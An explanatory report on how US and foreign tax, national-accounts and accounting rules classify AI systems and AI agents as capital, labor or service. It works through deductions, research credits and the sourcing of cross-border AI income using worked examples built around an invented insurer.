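# Classifying advanced AI as capital, labor or agent in tax and accounting law

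## What do capital, labor and agent mean in law and economics?

Tax codes, national accounts and accounting standards sort the economy into a few categories. People supply labor. Firms, households and governments own capital, such as buildings and machines. Legal persons, which include corporations as well as human beings, own property, make contracts and owe tax. Artificial intelligence (AI) fits these categories awkwardly. An AI system can do work for which firms used to pay wages, such as answering customers' complaints or writing computer programs, but lawyers and accountants treat it as equipment, software or a service that a firm buys, builds or rents.

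A lot of tax revenue depends on how the law classifies AI. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget estimates for the US Congress, expects payroll taxes to raise $1.8 trillion in 2026 and the corporate income tax to raise $404 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* puts taxes on workers at around 84 percent of US federal revenue. That figure is probably too high because it seems to include all individual income tax, some of which people owe on dividends, capital gains and business profits. Still, the US government relies largely on taxing wages, so it has reason to care what happens when firms start paying software vendors instead of employees.

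### Capital, labor and legal persons

To an economist, capital is something people have produced that its owner uses over time to make other things. Servers and software programs are capital in this sense, but money is not. The United Nations' *Introduction* to the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for measuring economies, classifies machines, buildings and other produced things as fixed assets if a producer uses them for more than a year. Goods and services that production uses up sooner are intermediate consumption. A bakery's oven is a fixed asset, and its flour is intermediate consumption.

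Labor is work done by human beings, usually for pay. National accountants do not count a worker's skill as a fixed asset, although it somewhat resembles capital because it takes years to acquire and brings returns for decades. The United Nations' reason is that nobody can learn on a student's behalf, so acquiring knowledge is not a process of production. Accountants record an employer's spending on staff training as intermediate consumption. The reasoning about learning does not easily apply to an AI model, whose "skill" is stored in a file that the owner can copy or sell.

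A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts and owe tax under the law. For federal tax purposes, the U.S. Code lists individuals, trusts, estates, partnerships, associations, companies and corporations as persons, but not software. Congress could add software, since the corporation is a legislature's invention, as the tax scholar Xavier Oberson told Transformer.

National accountants have a similar concept, the institutional unit, which can own assets, incur liabilities and deal with others in its own right. They count something as production only if such a unit controls it and takes responsibility for it. They therefore count fish that breed in a fish farm as output, but not fish that breed in the open ocean. By the same logic, whatever an AI system produces is the output of the firm that runs it.

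### Legal agents and AI agents

The word "agent" causes more confusion than the other two. In law, an agent is a person with authority to act for another person, the principal, so that the agent's acts bind the principal. If a purchasing manager orders 500 laptops within her authority, her employer must pay for them. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, requires the principal to show assent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent to consent. The Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal*, a model instruction for federal juries, likewise requires an agreement and a right to control how the agent does the work.

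An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The name is a technical term and gives the system no legal standing. An AI agent might order the same 500 laptops, but there is no second person who can consent to act as the agent. Agency law may still be a useful guide because it deals with the seller, who needs to know whom they are doing business with. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that computer scientists' theories of software agents have mostly left out such third parties.

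Economists use "agent" in a third sense, to mean anyone who makes economic decisions. In the national accounts, the "economic agents" are households, companies, nonprofits and governments.

The first two meanings have very different tax consequences. The purchasing manager is a person and owes tax on her salary, while the AI agent has no salary and owes no tax. Any income from the AI agent's work belongs to the person or company that deploys it.

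### What an AI company builds and sells

An AI company buys or rents very large numbers of chips and runs them in data centers. The industry calls their combined capacity compute. To train a model, engineers process huge amounts of text and other data on the chips and adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does well at its tasks. The weights are stored in an ordinary computer file that is expensive to produce and almost free to copy. Answering customers' requests also takes chips and electricity. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are small units of data such as a word or part of one, and companies often charge by the token. To make an agent, developers run the model in a loop. Software gives it a task, lets it use tools such as a browser or a database, feeds back the results and repeats until the task is complete. Customers may pay for agents by the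 token, by the month or by the finished job. A single company can therefore own equipment (the chips) and something valuable without physical form (the weights), and sell a metered service that its customers use in place of new staff.

### Three bodies of rules with three purposes

Legislators write tax law to settle who owes the government how much. Statisticians compile national accounts to measure what a country produces and who gets the income. Accounting standards are meant to help investors and lenders judge how a company is doing. Because their purposes differ, the three can classify the same item differently without contradicting one another.

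The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Thor Power Tool v. Commissioner* (1979) that tax law need not follow financial accounting. Thor, a toolmaker, had marked down spare parts that it did not expect to sell but kept in case there was demand. The markdown followed accepted accounting principles and reduced Thor's taxable income, but the tax authorities disallowed it and the Court agreed. The Court reasoned that accountants lean toward understating profit because their job is to keep investors and creditors from being misled. The goal of the income tax is "the equitable collection of revenue", which gives a tax collector no reason to prefer understatement. The Court also worried that if accounting choices determined taxable income, a company could largely decide its own tax bill.

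With equipment, the disagreement is mostly about timing. Suppose a firm buys servers for $10 million and expects them to last five years. Under depreciation, it deducts the cost over those five years, say $2 million a year. Under expensing, it deducts all $10 million in the year of purchase. The total deduction is the same, but at the 21 percent federal corporate rate, expensing saves $2.1 million in tax at once, while depreciation saves $420,000 a year for five years. If the first saving comes immediately and the firm discounts later ones at 8 percent a year, the five savings are worth about $1.81 million today, roughly $290,000 less than the saving from expensing.

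Congress has often sped up these deductions to encourage investment, and its recent run of "bonus" depreciation began in 2002. Taxable profits fell in the bonus years and rose afterward. The bonus deductions did not affect pre-tax profits in the national accounts, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Corporate Profits* (2019), because the bureau estimates how much capital is used up in production and ignores the tax schedule.

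Such gaps can last for decades. The Congressional Budget Office (2023) found that corporations' economic profits had grown relative to the US economy while their federal tax payments stayed stable, and that changes in the tax rate could not explain the difference. The tax base no longer tracked economic profits. Classifying AI as capital in economic statistics therefore doesn't settle how Congress should tax it, and a special tax on AI would not require anyone to classify it as labor.

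### Tax bases, returns and rents

A tax base is the income, spending or property on which a government charges a tax. The base of a payroll tax is wages. Employers, employees or both pay it, and the money usually funds social insurance. The base of the corporate income tax is profit after deductions, so the timing rules above matter a great deal, especially once profit is split into two parts.

The normal return is the minimum an investment must earn to be worth making, and economic rent is any return above that. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, treat the distinction as crucial because a tax discourages investment only when it falls on the normal return. They note that, in theory, a tax with full expensing and no deduction for interest falls on rent alone.

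If investors require an 8 percent return, $10 million of equipment that brings in $10.8 million a year later and is then worthless earns exactly the normal return. Expensing the equipment at a 21 percent tax rate saves the firm $2.1 million at the start. A year later the government collects 21 percent of $10.8 million, or $2.268 million, which is worth $2.1 million at the start when discounted at 8 percent. This cancels the initial saving, so the effective tax rate on the investment (the tax actually borne as a share of income) is zero. If the equipment instead brings in $12 million, the government collects $2.52 million, worth about $2.33 million at the start. Its net gain of about $233,000 is 21 percent of the rent, also measured in starting-date dollars.

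Real tax systems fall short of this. The government would have to give as much relief for losses as it takes in tax on gains, but in the United States taxable income cannot fall below zero, as the Congressional Research Service's *Minimum Taxes on Business Income* (2021) explains. A firm with no profit to deduct against gets no check for its $2.1 million. Korinek and Lockwood raise the further problem that a very high return may just be the reward for a risky bet that paid off.

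### The labor share

The labor share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, and its level depends on how it is measured. The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides workers' compensation by output in the nonfarm business sector. By that measure, the share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). A broader measure, all pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

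Much of the other half went to depreciation and tax rather than to capital's owners. In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, a Tax Foundation analysis, DiSalvo and York point out that nearly 17 cents of each dollar of gross income is depreciation, which covers the replacement of worn-out assets and is nobody's income, and that almost 10 cents more is tax. Without those, employees got 68.3 percent of the income people received in the second quarter of 2026, compared with about 69 percent in the late 1940s and about 75 percent in the 1970s. These figures are less dramatic than the headlines, but by the same accounting, income that clearly belongs to capital rose from 17 percent in 2000 to 22.6 percent. The biggest jump came in 2020 and 2021, before the release of today's AI tools, so the decline in employees' share is weak evidence about AI either way.

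### One firm, four purchases

An invented firm makes the classifications easier to compare. It is a US insurer with claims to process, and in one year it spends $10 million on each of four things:

- Servers with AI chips, which it installs in its own building, loads with a freely available model and expects to use for about five years.
- Training a model of its own. The money goes on engineers' pay, rented compute and data, and the firm ends up owning a file of weights.
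- A one-year subscription to AI agents. The vendor keeps the chips and the weights, and when the year is over the insurer has nothing left unless it renews.
- Wages for 100 claims handlers at $100,000 each, before payroll tax.

Suppose each purchase gets the same number of claims processed. A customer waiting for a check could not tell the two purchases apart, but tax officials, statisticians and auditors do distinguish them, though not all by the same criteria. The second purchase is already a hybrid, since part of the model's cost is wages.

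### How to judge a classification

A good way of classifying AI has to do well on revenue, efficiency, workability and human bargaining power, and these goals can conflict.

The revenue question is whether the government still collects enough tax when the insurer moves $10 million from wages to a subscription. Korinek and Lockwood show that, as a matter of arithmetic, the most a labor tax can raise as a share of output approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100 percent.

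Efficiency concerns choices that firms make only because of tax. If claims handlers do the job better than AI agents, but the insurer replaces them because software isn't subject to payroll tax, the economy is worse off. It is also worse off if the agents would do the job better but a tax on AI stops the insurer from using them.

Workability is the plainest test, and more proposals probably fail it than any other. In Bloomberg Government's report, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, asked, "What counts as one robot?" He had the same doubts about tokens. The economist Spencer Bastani told Transformer that it is hard to say whether a given machine replaces workers or adds to a firm's capital. The insurer's agents may do both in one afternoon, and the insurer has a clear incentive to choose whichever description costs it less.

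Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose something by refusing. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) calls the labor share a barometer of who has the upper hand between labor and capital, but it is a rough measure. Tariff revenue, for instance, lowers the labor share of gross income, as DiSalvo and York note, even if no worker has lost bargaining power. A more direct test is what the insurer would lose by refusing a raise to its 100 claims handlers if they threatened to quit. The less the AI subscription that could replace them costs after tax, the less the insurer would lose, and the weaker the handlers' bargaining power would be.

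## How does income tax law treat the cost of an AI system?

A US corporation saves 21 cents in federal income tax for each dollar it deducts. It can deduct nearly everything it spends on running the business, including the full cost of an AI system, but the timing of the deduction can depend on how the purchase is classified. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 removed most of these timing differences. Firms can now usually deduct equipment and domestic research in the first year, just as they deduct wages.

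### The four purchases in their first year

Suppose the insurer with claims to process has enough profit to use every deduction. Section 168(k) of the tax code, the "bonus depreciation" rule, covers its $10 million of servers. In interim guidance, the IRS (2026) describes a permanent 100 percent first-year deduction for qualifying property acquired after January 19, 2025. Under the earlier rule, the bonus was 40 percent for 2025 and was falling by 20 percentage points a year. For servers installed in 2026, the insurer would have deducted $3.6 million in the first year, made up of a 20 percent bonus and a fifth of the remaining cost under the usual schedule for computers.

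The rule generally covers tangible property with a tax life of 20 years or less, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. That excludes a data center's shell but not most of its contents. The accounting firm BDO's *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know* lists cooling systems, electrical systems and AI hardware among the items that could qualify, and advises owners to record the cost of these items separately during construction.

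The cost of training a model falls under section 174A, which allows an immediate deduction for domestic research. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-28* (2025) treats any amount a firm spends on developing software as a research cost. The insurer can therefore deduct its engineers' pay, the rented compute and, if it counts as a development cost, the data. From 2022 to 2024, firms had to deduct such costs over five years, starting at the middle of the first, so the insurer could have deducted only $1 million in the first year. The cost of research done abroad must still be deducted over 15 years. If the insurer's engineers trained the same model in Canada, the first-year deduction would be about $333,000.

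The subscription and the wages are ordinary business expenses under section 162, so the insurer deducts them as it goes, with a small exception for prepayment. If the insurer uses the accrual method and buys a block of tokens in December to use the next year, it generally has to wait until then to deduct them, as the accounting firm Aprio's *AI Spend and the R&D Credit* (2026) explains. By contrast, it can immediately deduct the full cost of a server it installs in December.

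| Purchase ($10 million each) | Section | First-year deduction | First-year tax saving | First-year deduction in 2026 without the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 168(k) | $10 million | $2.1 million | $3.6 million |
| Training a model in the US | 174A | $10 million | $2.1 million | $1 million |
| Training a model abroad | 174 | $333,000 | $70,000 | $333,000 |
| One-year subscription | 162 | $10 million | $2.1 million | $10 million |
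| Claims handlers' wages | 162 | $10 million | $2.1 million | $10 million |

A company can deduct its domestic research costs immediately or spread them over at least 60 months, and some firms may prefer to spread them. *OBBBA Restores R&E Expensing, Alters Multinational Tax Strategy* (Tucker, Abdoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a very large deduction can reduce taxable income so far that the company loses part of a separate tax break for export income.

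### Do early deductions favor machines?

Tax analysts disagree about whether these rules favor machines over people. In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) say they do. The three work at the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a think tank that wants large corporations to pay more tax. They compare a $500,000 machine, which a firm can deduct at once, with $500,000 in wages paid to an employee over ten years, which the firm deducts over those years. Writing for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors full expensing, Muresianu replies in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* that firms could always deduct wages in full. He argues that the 2025 law only gave short-lived assets the same treatment as wages, and that most long-lived assets are still at a disadvantage.

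Muresianu has the stronger argument if the firm pays cash. The firm pays $500,000 for the machine at the start and saves $105,000 in tax, or 21 percent. If it instead pays the employee $50,000 at the start of each year, the tax savings are worth only about $76,000 today, discounted at 8 percent. But the wages are also worth less today, about $362,000, because the firm pays most of them later, so the government again bears 21 percent of the cost.

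The result changes if the firm borrows the $500,000 at 8 percent and repays a tenth of the principal at the end of each year. Its payments, including interest, are worth $500,000 today, so the tax saved by the immediate deduction already covers 21 percent of them. Yet the firm can also deduct the interest, which saves it tax worth about another $34,500 today. The government may recover some of that by taxing the lender, although a pension fund would owe nothing on the interest. Federal law also caps the interest that large firms can deduct in a year. Wamhoff and colleagues want a much tighter limit, and they note that many supporters of expensing think it becomes a tax shelter when a firm can also deduct nearly all its interest.

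Early deductions are also worth more for assets that last longer. Expensing the $10 million of servers gains the firm about $290,000. Expensing an electrical system of the same cost, which the firm would otherwise deduct evenly over 15 years, gains it about $806,000. The firm gains nothing on a one-year subscription. The 2025 law therefore benefits the owner of a data center, especially one who borrows to build it, more than the insurer choosing between AI agents and claims handlers. The insurer's choice depends more on payroll tax.

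### What the big technology companies saved in 2025

ITEP's *Corporate Tax Avoidance* estimates that the four largest owners of AI data centers saved a total of about $69 billion in tax in 2025. ITEP uses companies' annual reports to investors to calculate each company's saving, taking 21 percent of its US pretax profit and subtracting the federal income tax it paid. The table, in billions of dollars, includes the parts of the saving most relevant to AI.

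| Company | US profit | Effective tax rate | Total saving | Depreciation | Research expensing | Research credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 144.4 | 7.9% | 19.0 | 3.3 | none listed | 2.1 |
| Microsoft | 100.9 | 2.4% | 18.7 | 12.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | 89.0 | 1.4% | 17.5 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Meta | 79.4 | 3.6% | 13.9 | 4.9 | 12.6 | 3.9 |

The savings are very large by past standards. The previous record for a single company was JPMorgan Chase's $5.2 billion in 2024, according to Groz (2026), a journalist at The American Prospect. In an earlier count by ITEP, *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026), Nvidia, JPMorgan and these four companies together received more than 40 percent of all the corporate tax breaks identified for 2025.

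These totals include tax breaks for stock options and export income, and the depreciation covers Amazon's warehouses as well as its servers, so the totals don't measure a subsidy to AI. Meta's listed breaks, including $4.3 billion for stock options, add up to far more than its total saving, so other items must have raised its tax bill. The research figures for 2025 may also include a one-time catch-up, because the new law let companies immediately deduct any domestic research costs from 2022 to 2024 that they had not yet deducted.

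Depreciation and research expensing mainly postpone tax. Deductions for new equipment hold down a company's tax bill while its spending on data centers keeps growing, but the bill rises if that spending levels off.

The estimated revenue from a repeal shows the difference between postponed tax and lost tax. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), would exclude AI data centers from bonus depreciation. The Tax Foundation estimates that this would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, only a little more than the $26.7 billion that the four companies saved through depreciation of all kinds in 2025 alone. Senator Ron Wyden's white paper for the Senate Finance Committee goes further. It proposes removing the existing investment incentives for data centers and adding an excise tax, which would raise revenue every year.

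The corporate minimum tax takes back little of what companies gain from expensing, so a rate as low as Amazon's 1.4 percent is still possible. Since 2023 the largest corporations have owed at least 15 percent of an adjusted version of the profit they report to investors. But Congress lets them use tax depreciation in that adjustment, and Tucker and colleagues describe a 2026 IRS notice that allows something similar for the catch-up deductions on research.

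### State tax breaks for data centers

According to Bloomberg Tax, 38 states offer some form of tax incentive for data centers, including sales-tax exemptions for equipment and servers, and 28 of those states considered bills in 2026 to reduce or end those incentives. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) also lists reductions in local property tax among the ways the tax system helps fund the AI boom.

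A sales-tax exemption is a permanent saving. At a rate of 6 percent, it would save the buyer of $10 million of servers $600,000. Without the exemption, the buyer could have deducted the sales tax as part of the servers' cost, so the net gain is $474,000, compared with $290,000 from federal expensing. The state exemption can therefore be worth more than federal expensing for equipment that wears out quickly.

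The insurer probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption. States tend to reserve them for big projects, and Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, generally requires an investment of $150 million. A cloud company can therefore buy a server tax-free that the insurer would have to pay tax on, which makes renting AI a little cheaper than owning it. No state charges sales tax on wages, so the exemption removes a tax from AI that never applied to employing claims handlers. But many other businesses still pay sales tax on their machines.

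State income taxes can pull the other way. California, for instance, does not follow federal bonus depreciation, according to BDO's *Data Center Dangers*.

### When an AI agent does research

Tax law stops treating people and machines equally when the work is research. Section 41 gives firms a research credit on top of the deduction, and a credit reduces tax dollar for dollar. According to the accounting firm PwC, the simpler of two methods sets the credit at 14 percent of the year's qualifying costs above half the average for the previous three years. But a firm must either subtract the credit from its research deduction or accept a credit that is 21 percent smaller.

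Suppose a software company spends an extra $1 million on developing a new fraud detector, and that the work itself qualifies as research. Before the 21 percent adjustment, the extra credit in that year depends on whom or what the company pays for:

- **Its own engineers.** The full $1 million of wages counts, which adds $140,000 to the credit.
- **Rented computers.** The full amount counts here too, but only if someone else owns and operates the computer, it stands off the company's premises and the company is not its primary user.
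- **An outside contractor.** Only 65 percent counts, which adds $91,000. The company must have a right to the results and must owe the money even if the research fails.
- **Its own chips.** Nothing counts, because the credit leaves out property that a firm can depreciate.

These conditions come mostly from the IRS's *Qualified research expenses*, a regulation of 1989. An AI agent fits several of them at once, because it does what an engineer would do, it runs on rented computers, and the company buys its work from an outside firm. In one of the regulation's examples, a company pays an agency $400 for a temporary secretary who spends a week typing up laboratory results. The company can count 65 percent of the fee, because the typing would qualify if an employee did it. By analogy, it could also count 65 percent of the fee for an AI agent that did the same typing. If the company instead describes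 the AI agent's fee as computer rental, all of it may count.

Aprio says the IRS has published no guidance on how AI costs fit the credit. The firm advises clients to first check whether an agent that replaces staff qualifies as computer rental, and to try contract research if it doesn't. It thinks metered billing suggests computer rental, while a flat monthly fee is generally a software license, which earns no credit. On this reading, the same agent doing the same work could add $140,000, $91,000 or nothing, depending largely on the contract. Aprio sells advice on claiming the credit, so the IRS may well take a narrower view.

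The computer rental rules are a poor guide because they were written with mainframes in mind. The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot* reports that Congress kept the category in 1986 to help small businesses that could not afford their own computer, and that the Treasury has not revised its three conditions since 1989. One condition is that the taxpayer not be the computer's "primary user", a term neither Congress nor the Treasury has defined. A start-up that buys tokens on shared servers probably meets this condition. A developer that rents an entire cluster for months to train a model may not, although it spends far more on computing for research.

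Other parts of the credit are written for human researchers. Chemicals and other supplies count only if an employee, or a person acting like one, uses them in the research. On a literal reading, chemicals used in an automated laboratory that an AI agent ran alone would not count. The IRS's *Audit Techniques Guide* (2005) tells examiners that identifying the employees and working out what they did is perhaps the most important phase of an audit, and suggests payroll records, job descriptions and appointment books as evidence. An AI agent has none of these, but its usage logs may be more precise than an appointment book.

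The credit is unusual in income tax because it favors people over machines. A company that replaces its researchers with its own chips keeps the immediate deduction but loses the credit on their wages. A company that rents the AI instead may keep both the deduction and the credit.

### Where an AI agent does its research

Both the credit and the immediate deduction depend on where the research happens. Section 41 excludes research outside the United States, Puerto Rico and US possessions. The tax consultancy Swanson Reed quotes this exclusion and reads it as a purely geographical test. The deduction rules use the same definition. According to a Mondaq summary of IRS guidance from 2023, the deciding factor is likewise where the research is performed.

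That test is easy to apply to a person. In eCFR's *Qualified research for taxable years beginning before January 1, 1986*, a regulation still in the federal rulebook, a scientist divides her time between a US laboratory and a test station in Antarctica, and her employer divides her wages accordingly.

Suppose an engineer in Boston gives an AI agent a week of experiments to run, and the vendor's software sends the work to servers in Iceland. The research is domestic if it happens where the engineer is, but foreign if it happens where the agent's computations run. The vendor might also move the job between countries overnight without telling its customer. State research credits raise an equivalent question, and Aprio reports that it is still unclear whether computing costs are assigned to the team's location or the servers' location.

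Treating $10 million of research as foreign rather than domestic cuts the first-year tax saving from $2.1 million to $70,000. The company gets the same total deduction over the full 15 years, but at an 8 percent discount rate the delay costs it about $854,000, and it may also lose the research credit. If the project fails and the company abandons the results of the foreign research, it must still deduct the cost over the original 15 years.

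Treating research as taking place where the engineer works seems more sensible while people still design the experiments and judge the results, and it is much easier to audit. The rule becomes weaker as agents take over those tasks, because a company could keep one supervisor in Boston and call everything the agents did abroad domestic. The drawback of using the servers' location instead is that customers' tax bills would depend on where a vendor's software routed their work.

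### Britain and South Korea

Britain treats equipment nearly the same way. Since April 2023 companies have been able to deduct the full cost of most new machinery in the year they buy it, and Parliament made the rule permanent in 2024. At the 25 percent main rate of corporation tax, buying £10 million of servers cuts a company's tax by £2.5 million in the first year, the same as paying £10 million in wages. Britain is less generous than the United States with the longer-lived parts of a data center, such as electrical and cooling systems, which generally get only a 50 percent first-year deduction. Its research relief is more up to date, because since 2023 companies have been able to claim for cloud computing and data licenses used in research without having to show that a rented server resembles a shared mainframe.

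South Korea relies more on tax credits for investment, which companies receive on top of ordinary depreciation. These credits subsidize the purchase because they don't reduce the company's later deductions. In 2017 the government cut its credit for equipment that raises productivity, including automation, from 3 to 1 percent of the cost for large companies and from 5 to 3 percent for medium-sized ones. Small companies kept their 7 percent credit. The change only reduced a subsidy, though newspapers called it the world's first robot tax.

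In 2019, when business investment was weak, the government announced that it would temporarily double the credit rate for large companies to 2 percent. It later merged the credit into a general investment credit, and lawmakers have since added AI to the list of strategic technologies that earn much higher rates.

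## How is income from selling AI work taxed, and where?

A company that sells AI work owes income tax on its profit, like any other business. But a country can tax a foreign seller only on certain kinds of income, so officials first have to determine what the company sold and where it earned the money.

Suppose the US insurer pays a vendor in Singapore $10 million for AI agents. The vendor's staff and servers are all in Singapore, which has no income tax treaty with the United States. If the vendor is selling a service, it owes no US income tax because it performs the service there. If it is licensing software for use in the United States, the insurer generally has to withhold 30 percent of the payment, or $3 million, and send it to the IRS. How the income is classified and where it is sourced also affect how much foreign tax a US company can credit against its US tax, according to PwC's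 *Key highlights of final and proposed cloud transactions regs*.

### Services, copies, rentals and licenses

In January 2025 the U.S. Treasury and the IRS issued final regulations for classifying digital transactions. Regulation 1.861-18 covers transfers of "digital content", and regulation 1.861-19 covers "cloud transactions", meaning remote access to computers, software and similar resources. Both apply only to the international parts of the tax code, though the Treasury has asked for comments on extending them to the rest.

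Digital content means a computer program or other digital material, such as a book or film, that is under copyright. It also includes works whose copyright has expired or whose creators placed them in the public domain. A seller can transfer a copy of the content or a right in the copyright, such as the right to sell copies to the public or to make an adapted version. The seller can also develop content for a customer, which is a service, or teach a customer secret development techniques, which the regulations call know-how.

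| What the customer gets | Label | Where US law places the income |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to a program | Service | Where the seller performs the service |
| A copy to keep | Sale of a copy | Where the seller produced it or, for a reseller, usually the buyer's billing address |
| A copy for a limited time | Rental | Where the customer uses the copy |
| A limited right to publish, perform or adapt a program | License | Where the customer uses the right |

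A customer who pays once for a perpetual "license" to use a program has bought a copy for tax purposes, since the contract's wording doesn't determine how the transaction is classified.

### Are model weights digital content?

Copyright protects the program that runs an AI model, but it may not protect the model's weights, because US copyright requires a human author and the weights come from automated training. Plowgian, Pepper and colleagues (2026), tax advisers at KPMG, assume in *No Need to Reboot* that copyright doesn't protect the weights. They also doubt that the weights count as part of the program under a rule that includes databases "incidental" to running the program, since the weights are what make the model useful. On this view, a model is partly digital content and partly something else, perhaps a trade secret.

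The Treasury left out material that copyright doesn't protect because anyone who receives such a file can copy and publish it unless a contract forbids this. If the regulations covered such files, they would label almost every transfer as a transfer of copyright rights, even if the buyer only wanted to use the file. Plowgian and colleagues nonetheless find it artificial to separate the weights from the program. Neither works without the other, and developers' contracts usually protect the weights much as copyright would.

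The distinction matters most when a cloud company pays a developer for a copy of its model and then sells its own customers access to it. Plowgian and colleagues expect the payment to be rent if the cloud company is mainly getting the program, and a royalty if it is mainly getting the weights. Their case for rent assumes that the developer transfers no copyright right. That assumption seems to conflict with the Treasury's explanation of the final regulations, under which a company using digital content to provide a cloud service is generally exercising a right to perform or display it publicly. If so, the payment for the program looks like a royalty too. US law uses the same rule to decide where rents and royalties arise, so the dispute has more effect abroad, where many treaties let a country tax royalties but not payments for the use of a program.

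### Remote access and fine-tuning

The argument about weights does not affect an ordinary subscriber, because the definition of a cloud transaction includes access to "other similar resources". That phrase covers weights whether or not copyright protects them, and every cloud transaction is classified as a service.

In 2019 the Treasury proposed to sort cloud transactions into services and rentals case by case. It dropped this approach because neither it nor the companies that commented could think of a realistic cloud transaction that was a rental. The provider normally keeps control of the servers and can replace one with another without asking the customer. Even a server that sits in the customer's building and serves nobody else can provide a service, if the provider owns and operates it and the customer reaches it through the provider's network. If the provider hands over a server for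 the customer to run, the regulation doesn't apply.

Many products combine a download with remote access. The regulations classify the whole transaction by its "predominant character", meaning the main benefit to the customer. If the seller can't reasonably determine that benefit, it looks at data on how typical customers use the product. Without such data, it considers other evidence, such as its marketing and what each part cost to develop.

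Fine-tuning is harder to classify. A customer supplies its own data, say 50,000 old insurance claims, and the vendor uses them to further train a separate copy of the weights. This creates a new file that is valuable to the customer, but the customer usually can't take it away or move it to another cloud company. Plowgian and colleagues therefore conclude that the customer has bought only remote access to the file, which is a service. A contract that let the customer leave with the file would weaken that conclusion.

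### Where does the work happen if nobody does it?

US law treats income from a service as arising where the seller performs it. The leading case on services delivered from a distance involved Piedras Negras Broadcasting, a Mexican radio company that broadcast mainly to American listeners and got nearly all its income from American advertisers. In 1942 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that its income was foreign, because its equipment and employees were in Mexico.

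The case favors the location of capital and labor over the location of customers. But the station had both in one place, so the court didn't need to decide how much each counted. An AI vendor, by contrast, may have researchers in California, servers in Iceland and nobody working on a particular customer's request.

A proposed rule, the IRS's *Source of Income From Cloud Transactions* (2025), would settle this with a formula. The vendor adds up three kinds of cost for a service:

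- **Intangible property:** spending on research for that line of products, plus royalties and the write-off of purchased technology.
- **Personnel:** the pay of employees who run, maintain or support the service, but not of those in sales, law or top management.
- **Tangible property:** depreciation and rent on servers and other equipment, ignoring bonus depreciation.

The share of the income that counts as American equals the share of these costs in the United States. Software has no obvious location, so the formula assigns all the intangible property costs to the places where the vendor's own research staff work, in proportion to their pay. The IRS acknowledges that as services become more automated, the software may be "the main force that is effectively performing the service", but it would still use the location of those staff to locate the software.

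Suppose a US vendor sells a one-year subscription to AI agents to an insurer in Portugal for $10 million. The agents run on servers in Iceland owned by a sister company, which the vendor pays for hosting. The vendor spends $3 million on research, with 80 percent of its research pay going to staff in the United States. It spends another $500,000 on operating staff, 60 percent of it in the United States. The US share of these costs is $2.7 million out of $3.5 million, so about 77 percent of the income, or $7.7 million, counts as US income.

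The Icelandic servers don't enter the calculation because the formula uses only the vendor's own staff and equipment, and a hosting fee is a payment for a service, not rent. If the vendor owned the servers and they depreciated by $1.5 million a year, the American share of the income would fall to 54 percent. Moving people has a larger effect. If the vendor kept the same hosting contract and customer but moved enough researchers abroad to cut the American share of research pay from 80 to 30 percent, the American share of the income would be 34 percent.

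The formula, like a research deduction based on where engineers work, makes less sense as AI does more of the research. The pay of a few remaining scientists could then determine where a vendor's whole research budget counted. NFTC (2025), a business group for companies that trade internationally, called the formula "novel". The IRS held a hearing on it in July 2025, according to Leddy's *IRS Makes a Move on Cloud Transaction Sourcing Rule*. BDO's *New IRS Rules for Digital Content and Cloud Transactions* (2026) still described it as a proposal in May 2026.

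### Can the customer's country tax the vendor?

Most tax treaties follow a model from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Under the model, Portugal can tax the US vendor's business profits only if the vendor has a "permanent establishment" there, which usually means a fixed place of business. The vendor has no office, staff or servers in Portugal, so Portugal collects no income tax from the sale.

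A government in that position has an incentive to call the payment a royalty. The OECD model doesn't let the customer's country tax royalties either, but many treaties do, and the US treaty with Portugal allows a tax of up to 10 percent. A 10 percent tax on the subscription would be $1 million, about 23 percent of the vendor's $4.34 million profit. The vendor might not be able to credit all of it against its US tax, because a company can credit foreign tax only up to the US tax on its foreign income. If the vendor had no other foreign income and divided its costs between US and foreign income in the same proportion as its revenue, it could credit only about $208,000 without special relief under the treaty.

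Plowgian and colleagues reject the argument, which they report some governments already make, that customers pay for the vendor's know-how. They reason that the customer gets the model's output and never learns how the model works, just as a client who hires an engineer doesn't become one. KPMG's clients would benefit from this reading, but it fits well with the OECD's official commentary, which treats a payment as one for know-how only if the buyer receives knowledge to use on its own account.

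Whether the vendor has a permanent establishment in Iceland depends on who controls the servers. Under the commentary, a website is not a place of business because it isn't tangible, but a server can be one if the company doing business through it owns or leases it and operates it. A hosting contract normally doesn't create a permanent establishment, even if the customer chooses the data center. The vendor therefore has no permanent establishment in Iceland, though its sister company pays Icelandic tax on its own profit.

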